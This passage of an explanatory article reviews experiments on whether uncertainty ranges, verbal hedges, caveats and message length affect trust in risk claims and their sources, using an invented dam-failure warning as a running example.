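# Do Length and Hedging Change Public Trust in Technical Risk Claims?

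## What is being asked, and how trust is measured

Uncertainty communication means telling an audience how far it can rely on a fact, a number or a forecast, as well as stating it. Food regulators, drug agencies, statistics offices and climate panels all do it to some degree, and risk researchers have studied its effect on audiences since at least the 1990s. Many organizations worry about that effect. An accurate account of a technical risk tends to be long, because the risk depends on many things, and qualified, because nobody knows all of them. Readers may take the length for evasion and the qualifications for incompetence. If they do, an organization explaining a risk or a change in its advice has to choose between being accurate and being believed.

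An invented case makes the choice easier to see. The engineers of a company that runs a dam put the chance that it fails this winter at 2%. The company could tell the town downstream in any of four ways:

- Flat: "There is a 2% chance that the dam will fail this winter."
- With a range: "There is a 2% chance that the dam will fail this winter (range between 1% and 4%)."
- With a verbal hedge: "There is a 2% chance that the dam will fail this winter, although the figure is uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower."
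- Long and fully qualified: "Our best estimate is that there is a 2% chance that the dam will fail this winter; the true figure probably lies between 1% and 4%. The estimate comes from water-pressure readings inside the dam wall. We have no readings from the eastern end, where the instruments broke in 2019, and we do not know how that section is holding up. Two outside engineers reviewed our work: one put the chance nearer 1%, the other nearer 4%. We will have new instruments in place by January and will publish a revised figure then, whichever way it moves."

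All four versions are based on the same engineering. Only the long one contains everything the company knows, and the fear is that it would leave the town trusting the company least.

### Two starting intuitions

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) report in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* that scientists hesitate to discuss the uncertainties in their work, journalists often leave them out, and physicians worry that they will overwhelm patients. This reluctance has some basis. Johnson and Slovic, risk researchers cited in the paper, found that admitting uncertainty gave people a general impression that the agency was honest, but this did not seem to make up for their doubts about its competence.

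People tend to have the fear on someone else's behalf, though. When the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on risks in food, asked people whether it should communicate uncertainty, 96% of respondents answered favourably. The few objections, as EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* records, came mainly from industry and from political decision-makers. They thought the information useful for scientists and for people like themselves, and worried that the general public would misread it and trust regulators less. (In an earlier focus-group study some members of the public did find it overwhelming.)

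Osman, Heath and Löfstedt (2017) argue in the abstract of *The problems of increasing transparency on uncertainty* that the drive for openness about uncertainty in the scientific process "does more harm than good". Their argument is aimed more narrowly at EFSA's guidance, which asked scientists to identify and describe every source of uncertainty in an assessment, assess the sources singly and together, work out how much each contributed, and document all of this. Osman and colleagues apply the guidance to a real case from 2008, when the European Commission gave EFSA five days to advise on melamine, a toxic contaminant, in foods containing Chinese milk products. The scientists lacked data on how much melamine the milk powder contained and how much Chinese chocolate people ate, but they still drew suitably qualified conclusions. A structured analysis would also have required them to judge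 how much each unknown mattered and to place that judgment on a probability scale or a colour code from red to green. Osman and colleagues call such ratings artificial and subjective because there is no benchmark to check them against.

They also expect the ratings to go wrong in use. Scientists gain more from sounding certain than unsure, so they will understate their doubts. Officials need a clear decision, so they will present any remaining doubt as certainty. Members of the public who read the full analysis may see doubt at every step and conclude that the whole enterprise is doubtful. The paper opens with Lewis Carroll's story of a country that made a map on a scale of a mile to the mile but never unfolded it, because the farmers said it would shut out the sunlight.

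This is persuasive as a complaint about paperwork but much weaker on trust. In the body of the paper, the claim is qualified with "may", and Osman and colleagues concede that no evidence base exists to settle it. They also cite research in which readers placed more trust in scientists and journalists when news stories carried caveats. Nothing in their case counts against a dam company that adds "range between 1% and 4%". Two years later, Osman, Ayton and colleagues (2019) took a milder position in *Evidence based uncertainty*. They applauded EFSA's effort and asked it to test its claims, repeating the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's maxim that nobody should release an untested risk message any more than an untested drug. Others have since run such tests. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, pooled 28 of them and found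 no overall effect on trust in the source.

The opposite intuition is that openness earns trust. The World Health Organization's outbreak guidelines assume this, according to *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions* (2021). The philosopher Onora O'Neill has a more careful version, which *Conducting fit‐for‐purpose food safety risk assessments* (2019) summarizes. She argues that an organization should aim to be trustworthy and let people see that it is, rather than aim to be trusted, because trust is for the audience to give. She does not want it to publish everything, but people should be able to find the information, understand it, use it and, if they wish, check it. She and Osman would probably agree about the six-step analyses.

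Leaving out uncertainty can also do harm, though the harm may come later. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019), a review that preceded the group's experiments, cites the British government's September 2002 dossier on Iraq's weapons. The underlying intelligence assessments warned that the evidence was limited, but the dossier did not make those warnings clear enough. In effect, it presented its claims without hedging, and for a time it swayed public opinion considerably. After the invasion, investigators found no active weapons of mass destruction, and an official inquiry, the Butler Review, called the omission a serious weakness.

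### Trust in the claim, trust in the source

Part of the disagreement comes from using "trust" to mean two things. Trust in the claim is how reliable people think a particular statement or number is, and trust in the source is how honest and competent they think the person or organization behind it is. The town could think the dam company competent and honest but still doubt the 2% figure, or think the company dishonest but accept the figure because a neighbour who is an engineer agrees with it.

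In their experiments, van der Bles and colleagues asked how reliable and trustworthy the numbers were and, separately, how trustworthy the writers of the report were. Weber, Lee and Kosson (2026) make the same distinction in *Communicating Risk in the Age of Misinformation*, a review of 69 studies, but many researchers do not. Iordanou, Antoniou and De Vos (2026) reviewed 124 studies in *Public Trust in Science* and found no agreed definition of trust. Some scholars use "credibility" or "trustworthiness" instead of "trust", and two scales with the same name may measure different things. So a headline such as "hedging lowers trust" means little unless the reader knows what question people answered.

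Trust in the source has parts of its own. Aristotle thought that a persuasive speaker needed practical intelligence, a virtuous character and good will, and modern questionnaires have kept his list almost intact. Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015), in *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, had 237 people read an invented blog post in which a scientist described his own study of a brain-enhancing drug. The readers then rated him on pairs of opposites, with seven points between the two ends. Their answers fell into three clusters:

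| Part of trust in the source | Hendriks and colleagues' name | Sample pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Expertise | competent–incompetent, qualified–unqualified |
| Honesty | Integrity | honest–dishonest, sincere–insincere |
| Goodwill | Benevolence | moral–immoral, considerate–inconsiderate |

The clusters overlap. Honesty and goodwill correlated at 0.63, where 1 means that two ratings always rise and fall together, while competence and goodwill correlated at 0.37. In *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) measured openness, for instance to feedback, as a fourth part of trust. They also asked people whether they would let scientists' guidance influence their own choices, for example about lifestyle, as described in *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries*. This question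 comes closer to measuring behaviour than any rating of character does.

The split matters because admitting uncertainty may make a source seem more honest but less competent, as Recchia, Moser and Freeman (2024) point out in *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information*. In one study they cite, a source's discussion of uncertainty made it seem more honest to 66% of participants. If a survey asks only "How much do you trust the company?", the two effects can cancel out, and the researchers will see no change in trust.

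A fall in trust in the claim is often reasonable. Someone who hears "2%" and then learns the range finds out that the figure is less exact than it looked, and should rely on it less. Van der Bles and colleagues argue that readers who had never considered that an unemployment figure might be off can reasonably trust it less once they know that it might be. Suppose the town would move its elderly residents out at a 3% risk. People who read only "2%" would leave them where they are, while people who read the range can see that the true risk may already be above 3%, so they trust the number less and are better placed to decide.

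Trusting the source less is harder to justify, because a company that reports its own margin of error has given no sign of dishonesty. Even so, a range of 0.1% to 40% would be a fair reason to wonder whether the engineers are competent. An experiment can show that trust in the 2% figure dropped, but no one has a standard for how far it should have dropped.

### Kinds of uncertainty and ways of wording it

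The long warning contains three kinds of uncertainty, and readers may react differently to each. Gretton and Mastroianni, two behavioural scientists in the Canadian government, define all three in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (2025). The lack of instruments at the eastern end creates epistemic uncertainty, a known gap in knowledge, which they call "deficient" uncertainty. The range from 1% to 4% is technical uncertainty, meaning imprecision in a measurement or estimate. The disagreement among engineers is consensus uncertainty, a term that also covers studies with conflicting results. In their 2019 review, van der Bles and colleagues use "epistemic" more broadly for anything that people do not know but could in principle find out, including error ranges.

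The 2% reflects chance, because whether the dam fails depends partly on weather that nobody can know in advance. The range, the gap and the disagreement reflect uncertainty about whether 2% is the right number.

Writers can express technical uncertainty in figures ("between 1% and 4%") or in words ("somewhat higher or lower"). Words leave readers to guess the size of the error, and one person takes "somewhat" to mean 2.1% while another takes it to mean 10%.

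A hedge is any wording that limits a claim. Gretton and Mastroianni separate lexical hedges, which are single words or short phrases such as "may" in "The dam may fail", from discourse-based hedges, which state a limitation outright, such as "We have no readings from the eastern end." The second example gives the reader much more information.

Length is separate from all of this, and so is argument quantity, the number of separate reasons a message gives. The flat warning has 12 words and the long one has 97, but the long one gives only one reason for the 2%, the pressure readings. "The dam is old, the reservoir is full and the spillway is cracked" gives three reasons in 13 words. The long warning also ends with a commitment about what the company will do, which the town will judge by whether new figures appear in January. The flat and long warnings therefore differ in half a dozen ways,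 so if trust falls, comparing them can't show which difference caused it.

### How the experiments work

Most research on trust cannot isolate the effect of wording. Of the 69 studies that Weber and colleagues reviewed, 33 surveyed people at a single point in time and five were experiments. Such a survey may show that people who trust an agency also like its caveats, but not which came first.

In a randomized survey experiment, researchers write several versions of a message, randomly assign each participant to read one, and ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment spreads trusting and suspicious people about evenly across the versions, so any difference in the average answers beyond chance comes from the wording. In the first experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature.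 Some readers of the unemployment text saw only the estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work. Others also saw a minimum of 1,413,000 and a maximum of 1,555,000, or a statement that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The dam warnings with a range and with a verbal hedge follow the same design.

Now suppose that 500 townspeople read the flat dam warning and 500 the long one, and that they rate the company's trustworthiness from 1 to 7. The averages come out at 4.6 and 4.3. Whether a gap of 0.3 is large depends on how much individual answers vary, so researchers divide by that spread (the standard deviation, *s*) to get the effect size *d*:

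$$d = \frac{\bar{X}_{\text{flat}} - \bar{X}_{\text{long}}}{s} = \frac{4.6 - 4.3}{1.5} = 0.2$$

The usual benchmarks for *d*, from the statistician Jacob Cohen, are 0.2 for a small effect, 0.5 for a medium one and 0.8 for a large one. The primer *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (2013) calls these values arbitrary and notes that a reliable reduction in suicides would matter even at *d* = 0.1. Effects in social psychology are typically smaller, and *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions* (2026) cites 0.15, 0.36 and 0.65 as small, medium and large for that field.

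There is a more intuitive way to read *d*. Pick one person at random from each group and ask how often the one who read the flat warning gives the higher rating. Measured in units of *s*, the difference between two such people averages *d*, and because both of them vary it has a spread of √2. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the chance that the difference is above zero is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

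where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. This is the formula in *Not normal* (2026), a simulation study of effect sizes. At *d* = 0.2 it gives about 56%, against 50% for no effect at all. At 0.5 it gives 64%, and at 0.8 it gives 71%.

The 56% compares two different people, so it gives little information about how the wording affected either of them. It is easy to misread as the share of people whom the wording affected. *confusions about inference prediction and probability of superiority* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, warns that researchers commonly misuse the measure. A gap of 0.3 could mean that every reader of the long warning rated the company 0.3 points lower, or that one in ten rated it three points lower and the rest did not react. A dam company would want to know which of these happened, but the average does not distinguish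 them.

Sample size also affects what an experiment can detect. With 500 people in each group, a measured *d* of 0.2 has a 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) of about 0.08 to 0.32. With 100 in each group, the interval is −0.08 to 0.48. Because that interval includes zero, the researchers would report no significant difference, even though the measured drop in trust was the same.

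## Hedges and error ranges in news stories

Most people learn about scientific studies from the news, and journalists usually leave out the studies' limitations. For example, they report that "nanobombs" kill lung cancer without saying that this happened in mice. The communication researcher Jakob Jensen calls this streamlining. When he began studying it, nobody knew whether including the limitations would change what readers thought of the scientists.

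### Caveats from the scientist and from an outsider

In *Simplifying Science*, the dissertation behind his 2008 article, Jensen (2007) gave 910 undergraduates one news story each about cancer research. He used five stories, including one about whether lycopene, a pigment in tomatoes, can prevent prostate cancer. He wrote versions of each story with no caveats, a few or many, and attributed the caveats either to the scientists who had done the research or to uninvolved scientists. All the caveats were discourse-based hedges, such as a warning that a small sample makes the result unreliable.

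Readers trusted both the scientists and the journalist more when the story contained more caveats from the scientists responsible for the research, but not when the caveats came from outsiders. Gretton and Mastroianni note that ratings of the scientists' expertise stayed the same, so the scientists seemed more honest without seeming less competent. The caveats made little difference to how much readers learned, although they may have helped people who worried little about cancer and confused people who worried a lot.

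Who states the caveat matters, probably because speakers differ in what they stand to lose. Scientists gain from an impressive result, so when they point out its weaknesses themselves, readers have some evidence that they are not just promoting it. An outsider loses nothing by pointing out the same weaknesses, and readers may then see a dispute between experts or suspect that the first scientist was hiding something. Jensen varied only the speaker, so this explanation is an inference, but Gretton and Mastroianni cite a 2021 experiment by Steijaert, Schaap and Riet that fits it. In that experiment, people trusted scientists who admitted uncertainty more and were more willing to donate, because those scientists seemed less biased. The dam company would do better to announce the broken instruments itself than to let a newspaper find an engineer who will.

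The benefit to scientists has not held up consistently. In *News Coverage of Cancer Research*, Ratcliff, Jensen and colleagues repeated the test with people recruited in shopping malls. By Gretton and Mastroianni's account, hedging by the scientist responsible for the research raised the journalist's credibility this time but not the scientist's. In a later experiment, described in SciCommBites' *Hitting the brakes on the hype train*, Chelsea Ratcliff and Rebekah Wicke altered a *Newsweek* article about genetic markers for depression. Adding uncertainty had no average effect on trust in the scientists, but readers found the article more credible, and the scientists more objective, when the people involved in the research stated the uncertainty themselves.

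A strong hedge can also reduce trust. In a German experiment that Gretton and Mastroianni cite, a scientist estimated the prevalence of long COVID at 13% and then called the result "of limited significance". Participants trusted that scientist less than one who did not hedge. Gretton and Mastroianni suspect that the caveat was too strong, since it nearly cancelled the claim.

Jensen's later experiments dealt mostly with how cancer news makes people feel. *Including limitations in news coverage of cancer research* (Jensen, Carcioppolo and colleagues, 2011) tested four stories on 1,082 people. Those who read hedged versions were less fatalistic about cancer and slightly less prone to "nutritional backlash", a mixture of guilt, worry and anger about dietary advice. In this study, people who read stories that mentioned a second, outside researcher reported more trust in the medical professions.

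Jensen, Pokharel and colleagues (2017) followed up in *Communicating Uncertain Science to the Public* by giving 880 adults a cancer story with either low or high uncertainty, voiced by the responsible scientists ("disclosure") or by an unaffiliated scientist ("dueling"). According to the 2019 review by van der Bles and colleagues, fatalism and backlash were lower after disclosure than after dueling, but the amount of uncertainty no longer affected either. The study therefore reproduced the advantage of scientists voicing the uncertainty in their own work, but not the benefit of hedging itself. It provides no evidence about trust because it covered only fatalism, backlash and overload.

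### Honest imbeciles

A government agency explaining a toxic waste site is in a harder position than university scientists, against whom most students have no grudge. In 1992 the deputy head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told its staff that presenting risk assessments thoroughly, including their uncertainties, would raise public confidence in the agency's science. The EPA then paid the risk researchers Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic to test this claim.

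For *Explaining Uncertainty in Health Risk Assessment* (1994), Johnson and Slovic wrote mock newspaper stories about butydin, an invented chemical from an abandoned waste site. In one experiment, 180 people in Eugene, Oregon, read that the EPA put the added cancer risk at either one in a thousand or one in a million. Half the stories added that the true risk could be as low as zero or as high as ten times the estimate. Many readers did not notice whether their story gave a range. Among readers who noticed a risk figure, a fifth of those who had read a range reported a single number, and nearly half of those who had read a single number reported a range.

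Johnson and Slovic asked the 56 people who had correctly noticed the range what they thought of it. Of these, 66% agreed that the discussion of how much the risk might vary made the agency seem more honest, and 34% agreed that it made the agency seem less competent. These percentages do not show whether anyone held both opinions, but members of two focus groups did. One called the agency "The honest imbeciles". Another thought that the officials "should probably be fired" for giving such uncertain information, but also appreciated that they had given it.

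The 66% is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from people's reports of their own reactions, not from comparing their ratings with those of people who read a single number. When Johnson and Slovic did compare the groups, they found no obvious difference in how honest or trustworthy the story's information seemed. They tried again with 217 people and a better story, which was set in Eugene, explained that the range came from applying animal tests to humans, and added that uncertainty is normal in science. Readers of the range rated the EPA slightly more truthful and slightly less competent than readers of the single number did, but the differences were not statistically significant and could easily have been due to chance. People's existing views predicted their ratings much better. Those who saw serious environmental hazards near their own homes thought the EPA less honest, whichever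 version they read.

In the journal version, *Presenting Uncertainty in Health Risk Assessment*, Johnson and Slovic (1995) wrote only that discussing uncertainty may signal honesty and incompetence "for some people", which seems about right. In *Public Response to Uncertainty in Environmental Risk Estimates*, Johnson and Slovic (2003) reviewed four Oregon surveys with 949 volunteers and a mail survey of 213 people living within a mile of a New Jersey factory. The largest group in every study saw ranges as both honest and competent, but it was a minority overall. The factory's neighbours were the most suspicious. When asked why industry experts would give a range, 44% of them said the experts did not know the risk, and 32% suspected deception, usually to make the risk look smaller.

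About half of the Oregon respondents also said they would believe the highest number in a range. If the people below the dam did the same, many would read "2% (range between 1% and 4%)" as 4%. They might still trust the company, but they would be more worried about the risk than its engineers are.

### Ranges against words

Johnson and Slovic concentrated on ranges. Van der Bles and colleagues compared ranges with words, in four online experiments with 4,249 people in Britain and a test on the BBC News website. The first experiment was the one about unemployment, tigers and global temperature. In place of the range, one group read a sentence about "some uncertainty around this estimate", which "could be somewhat higher or lower". The average ratings came out as follows, with trust running from 1 to 7:

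| | Estimate only | With range | With sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the claim | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the source | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The hedging sentence lowered trust in the claim by one point (*d* = 0.75) and trust in the source by about a third of a point (*d* = 0.28). Trust in the claim also fell slightly after the error range, but the drop was not statistically significant. The topic made no meaningful difference, even though British people disagree much more about climate change than about tigers.

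Van der Bles and colleagues also tested whether the size of the error matters. They gave 877 people the unemployment figure with a range half as wide, equally wide or twice as wide as before, or with a statement that the number could be "slightly", "somewhat" or "a lot" higher or lower. People who read the wide versions did not find the number significantly more uncertain than people who read the narrow ones. Trust in both the claim and the source was about 0.3 points higher for the narrow versions than for the original ones, but the widest versions did not differ significantly from either. Readers with no background in labour statistics may not know whether a gap of 142,000 people between the minimum and the maximum is large. But the researchers admit that this can't explain why "a lot" did no worse than "somewhat".

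They then tried seven ways of expressing uncertainty in a short news article, with 1,200 readers. The article reported that British unemployment had fallen by 116,000. The table gives the change in trust in the claim compared with the article that mentioned no uncertainty:

| Wording | Change (7-point scale) |
|---|---|
| "by an estimated 116,000" | +0.13 |
| "by 116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" | −0.10 |
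| "there is a range around this figure: could be somewhat higher or lower" | −0.37 |
| "there is some uncertainty around this figure: It could be somewhat higher or lower" | about −0.5 |
| "by 116,000 (±99,000)" | about −0.5 |
| "by between 17,000 and 215,000" | about −0.5 |
| "by an estimated 116,000 (±99,000)" | about −0.5 |

Only the drops of about half a point were statistically significant. None of the seven wordings significantly lowered trust in the civil servants responsible for the figures.

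The word "estimated" did no harm because readers did not notice it. They rated "an estimated 116,000" no more uncertain than plain "116,000", and in the next experiment they did not notice "around" in "around 101,000" either. Journalists who add such a word to be careful are therefore not conveying uncertainty to their readers. Other single-word hedges also seem to have little effect, although style can matter. Gretton and Mastroianni cite a study by Durik and colleagues in which colloquial hedges such as "sort of" gave readers a worse impression of the writer, while professional ones such as "may" did not. This difference appeared only among readers who scored low on scientific reasoning.

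The rows with figures are harder to explain. "116,000 (±99,000)" and "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" describe the same error, but trust fell by about half a point after the first and hardly at all after the second. Perhaps people dislike the symbol or do not want to do the subtraction. A woman in one of Johnson and Slovic's focus groups had earlier said, "I hate plus or minus." Only about 150 people read each wording, so some of the gap may be due to chance.

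The fourth experiment used a more contentious subject, the number of people moving to Britain from the European Union. Its 1,050 participants matched the British population on age, gender and region, and van der Bles and colleagues had registered their hypotheses in advance. Trust in the claim fell from 3.90 to 3.28 among people who read that "there is uncertainty around the exact figure—it could be higher or lower". Neither a range nor a ± lowered it significantly, and no wording lowered trust in the civil servants. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the number and the civil servants less whichever wording they read, but the hedges did not affect them differently from other participants.

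### The pooled effects and the BBC test

Van der Bles and colleagues then pooled the two formats that all four experiments had included, the range after a central estimate and the explicit sentence:

| Compared with no uncertainty | Range | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | *d* = 0.43 | *d* = 0.88 |
| Trust in the claim | *d* = −0.15 | *d* = −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | *d* = −0.03 | *d* = −0.21 |

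In about 65% of random pairs, a person who read only the estimate will trust the number more than one who also read the sentence. The figure is 54% when the other person read the range instead. For trust in the source, the figures are 56% for the sentence and 51% for the range. The range's effect on trust in the source (−0.03) is indistinguishable from zero.

This is one team's summary of its own work, not a meta-analysis across research groups. The figure of −0.15 also describes the best numeric format. It excludes the ± and the range without a central estimate, which both did worse in the seven-wording experiment, because the team did not test them in all four experiments.

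No wording significantly raised trust in anything. Students in Jensen's study trusted scientists more for hedging, but those hedges were very different because the scientists named particular limitations of their own work. The sentence about unemployment comes from an anonymous report and doesn't explain what might be wrong with the figure.

On 15 October 2019 the BBC let the team vary a live story about the British labour market. Some visitors read that unemployment "unexpectedly rose to 3.9%", some that it rose to "an estimated 3.9%", and some to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". The previous figure, 3.8%, lies inside that range, so careful readers of the last version could work out that unemployment might not have risen. A link below the opening paragraph led to a two-minute survey, and the final sample was 1,531 people.

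Readers who saw the range found the figure slightly more uncertain than those who saw the plain version (*d* = 0.19). Neither "estimated" nor the range significantly changed trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. This result from a real news audience is encouraging, but the audience was unusual. About three-quarters of the participants were men, about three-quarters had a degree, and on average they already rated the statisticians' trustworthiness above 5 out of 7. The BBC story also didn't include the explicit sentence that had lowered trust in the online experiments, so the effect of that wording on a live news site is unknown.

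### COVID-19 figures in twelve countries

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with a more frightening subject than unemployment. In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, they tested 10,519 people in twelve countries, including Mexico and South Korea. Everyone read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who catch COVID-19 need hospital care. One group also read "(range between 10% and 34%)", and another read "There is some uncertainty about that percentage, it could be somewhat higher or lower".

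Trust in the claim fell by 0.15 points on the seven-point scale among readers of the range (*d* = −0.11) and by 0.26 points among readers of the sentence (*d* = −0.19). The range had no significant effect on trust in the people responsible for the number. The sentence reduced that trust by 0.12 points (*d* = −0.09), a drop so small that it showed up only when the researchers combined all twelve countries. People in France and Japan had lower baseline trust in the source than most, but the effects of the wordings on trust in the claim varied little between countries, except that the range lowered it more in South Korea than elsewhere.

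The ranking matches the British experiments, but here the sentence lowered trust in the claim only about a third as much. Perhaps readers in the spring of 2020 already assumed that any COVID-19 figure was uncertain. The sentence also understated the uncertainty, since the top of the real range, 34%, is double the 17% estimate, which is more than "somewhat higher". People who read the range had more reason to doubt the 17%, yet they trusted it more than people who read the sentence.

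Kerr and colleagues also tested forecasts, thinking that people might forgive uncertainty about the future more readily than uncertainty about the present. In May 2020 they told 2,309 people in Britain either that about 555 people a day had died of COVID-19 in the past week or that about 591 a day would probably die in the coming one. The ranges were 439 to 698 for the past and 371 to 1,081 for the future. The researchers used real figures to avoid misleading anyone during a pandemic, so the forecast also had a much wider range.

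The pattern was the same for both periods. The vague sentence lowered trust in the claim (*d* = 0.25 compared with no hedge), but the range did not measurably lower it, even for a forecast whose upper limit was nearly double the central figure. Neither affected trust in the source.

Some other researchers have found that ranges reduce trust. Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment by Kreps and Kriner in which people who saw projected COVID-19 deaths as a range trusted scientists less than people who saw a single number. Gretton and Mastroianni describe another, in which readers found a source less credible when it gave the risk of an acne drug's side effects as a range, unless the range was fairly narrow and the source was a local clinician. A company forecasting a dam failure is more like these sources than like a statistics office counting the unemployed, because people have more to lose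 if the company is wrong.

### Why a range might do less damage

Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that the precision of a range makes an admission of uncertainty look less like incompetence. Kerr and colleagues connect their results to ambiguity aversion, the preference for known risks over unknown ones. Most people would rather bet on drawing a red ball from a jar with 50 red and 50 black balls than from a jar whose mix they don't know. For the town, "between 1% and 4%" is more like the first jar, and "somewhat higher or lower" is more like the second.

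The trouble is that the experiments compared precise figures with vague words, so they cannot separate the effect of using words from the effect of being vague. Kerr and colleagues acknowledge that their verbal statement gave no indication of size. A fair test would need all four combinations, here for the dam's 2%:

| | Gives the size of the error | Leaves the size open |
|---|---|---|
| In figures | "between 1% and 4%" | "could be off by 1 percentage point or more" |
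| In words | "could be half as high or twice as high" | "could be somewhat higher or lower" |

Neither team tested precise words or vague figures. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses precise words when it ties terms such as "likely" to fixed probabilities. If "half as high or twice as high" worked as well as the numerical range, the problem would be vagueness rather than the use of words, and organizations would not need to avoid describing uncertainty in words.

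The existing results offer only partial evidence, and not all of it supports the precision theory. The ± was as precise as the range, but it did as badly as the vague sentence in the unemployment article. In the migration article it did no significant harm. Replacing "somewhat" with "slightly" or "a lot" tells readers more about the size of the error, but it did not reliably narrow the gap between words and figures.

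Another explanation is that readers take in less of the uncertainty when it comes as figures. In the British pool, the sentence made the number seem about twice as uncertain as the range did. In the study of COVID-19 deaths, people who read "range between 439 and 698" found the number no more uncertain than people who read no range at all. An exploratory analysis of the migration experiment also fits this explanation: the more uncertain people thought the number was, the less they trusted it, and this accounted for the whole effect of the hedges on trust. If this explanation is right, a range lowers trust only a little, and "estimated" not at all, because readers notice little or no added uncertainty.

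If trust in the claim fell in proportion to perceived uncertainty, the British results for the range (0.43 on uncertainty, −0.15 on trust) would imply that the sentence, which raised perceived uncertainty by 0.88, lowered trust by about 0.31. The actual drop was 0.55, so something else about the sentence also lowered trust. In the twelve-country study, the same rough calculation predicts a drop of 0.24 and the actual drop was 0.19, so no further explanation is needed. The survey's wording may also have exaggerated the contrast, because the sentence contains the word "uncertainty" and participants then rated how "certain or uncertain" the number was.

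An organization that has a range can use it without settling this question first. A range given alongside a central estimate performed best among the noticeable hedges in these experiments, and readers who take it in learn much more from it than from "somewhat". Kerr and colleagues therefore advise against replacing a known range with a general statement that there is some uncertainty.

Their advice does not help with the dam's eastern end, where the company has no readings and so cannot honestly give a range. The results for the vague sentence are a poor guide there, because van der Bles and colleagues and Kerr and colleagues used it in place of a range they had. The nearest evidence comes from Jensen's caveats and an experiment by Galvão and Mitchell, which Kerr and colleagues cite. Galvão and Mitchell told people that an estimate of British GDP was "likely to be revised as updated information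 becomes available", and trust in the source did not change. That caveat doesn't give the size of the error either, but readers can tell from it why the number might change.

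## How the number of arguments and the length of an explanation affect belief

Explaining why a number might change takes more words than saying "somewhat higher or lower", and explaining a whole change of policy takes even more. In *15 reasons you should read this article!*, Catapano, a marketing professor at the University of Toronto, reports that 59% of the 249 people she asked online thought a high number of arguments would persuade better than a low one. She also describes an older experiment that supports this view. Participants imagined that they were jurors and read one, four or seven arguments from the prosecution and from the defence. The more arguments either side gave, the more the jurors leaned its way.

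Most experiments of this kind measure agreement with a proposal or liking for a product. Few measure trust in the claim or its source, so their results don't apply directly to risk warnings.

### Three arguments or nine

In 1984 the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo tested whether the effect of extra arguments depends on how much the audience has at stake. Students read an editorial that gave either three or nine arguments for a new graduation exam, all of them strong or all of them weak. According to *論拠の質と数は区別しよう*, a Japanese summary of the study, some students read that the exam would start the next year, and others that it would start in ten years, long after they had left. Petty and Cacioppo had chosen the arguments in a pretest and made sure that the weak ones were no harder to understand than the strong ones. The students then rated the exam on nine-point scales such as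 good–bad and wise–foolish.

| Change to the editorial | Exam in ten years | Exam next year |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong arguments instead of three | More agreement | More agreement |
| Nine weak arguments instead of three | More agreement | Less agreement |

Students who would not have to take the exam agreed more with the editorial when it gave nine bad arguments than when it gave three. They seem to have noticed that it gave many reasons without considering how good they were. Students who would have to take the exam read the reasons, so the six extra bad ones made the case look worse to them.

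In a pilot study by Petty and Cacioppo, students with little at stake agreed more with a mixture of three strong and three weak arguments than with the three strong ones alone. Adding the weak arguments did not increase agreement among students with much at stake. Weaker arguments can also make a message less persuasive, which is called the dilution effect. Weaver, Hock and Garcia found in *"Top 10" Reasons* that milder reasons had this effect in official lists of reasons to quit smoking or to vote.

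Petty and Cacioppo built these results into a theory in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986). They describe two routes by which a message can change someone's mind. On the central route, people compare the arguments with what they already know and judge them on their merits. On the peripheral route, people rely on a cue that spares them this work, such as an attractive speaker, an expert's title or the sheer number of arguments. They compare the routes to two students taking a multiple-choice exam, one who has studied and works out the right answer, and one who hasn't and picks "b" because "c" was the answer to the last two questions.

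People take the central route only if they have both the motivation and the ability to judge the arguments. According to the theory, opinions formed that way last longer, stand up better to counterarguments and predict behaviour better. This matters to an organization that needs the public to keep believing it, because readers persuaded only by a message's length can easily change their minds after the next critical newspaper story.

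### The rule that length implies strength

Petty and Cacioppo changed the number of arguments, which also changes the number of words. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985) separated the two in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*. They suggested that people learn from experience that strong cases tend to be long and detailed, and apply the rule "length implies strength" when they cannot judge a case for themselves.

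To test this, they first gave students a few minutes to list facts they knew about protecting the environment and things they had done to protect it. A week or two later, 120 of these students read an interview with a biology student who opposed strong environmental protection. He always gave three arguments, in either a long version (about 160 words) or a short one (71 to 83 words) with essentially the same information. The arguments were either strong, with sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*, or weak, with sources such as a friend's father on the board of a car company.

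The table gives the students' opinions after reading, on a scale from 1 (very favourable to protection) to 15 (very unfavourable). Their average beforehand was 2.2, so a higher number means the interview persuaded them more. Each entry is a simple average of two groups of readers.

| What the student could recall on the topic | Long | Short | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
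| Little | 5.4 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Some | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Much | 3.5 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

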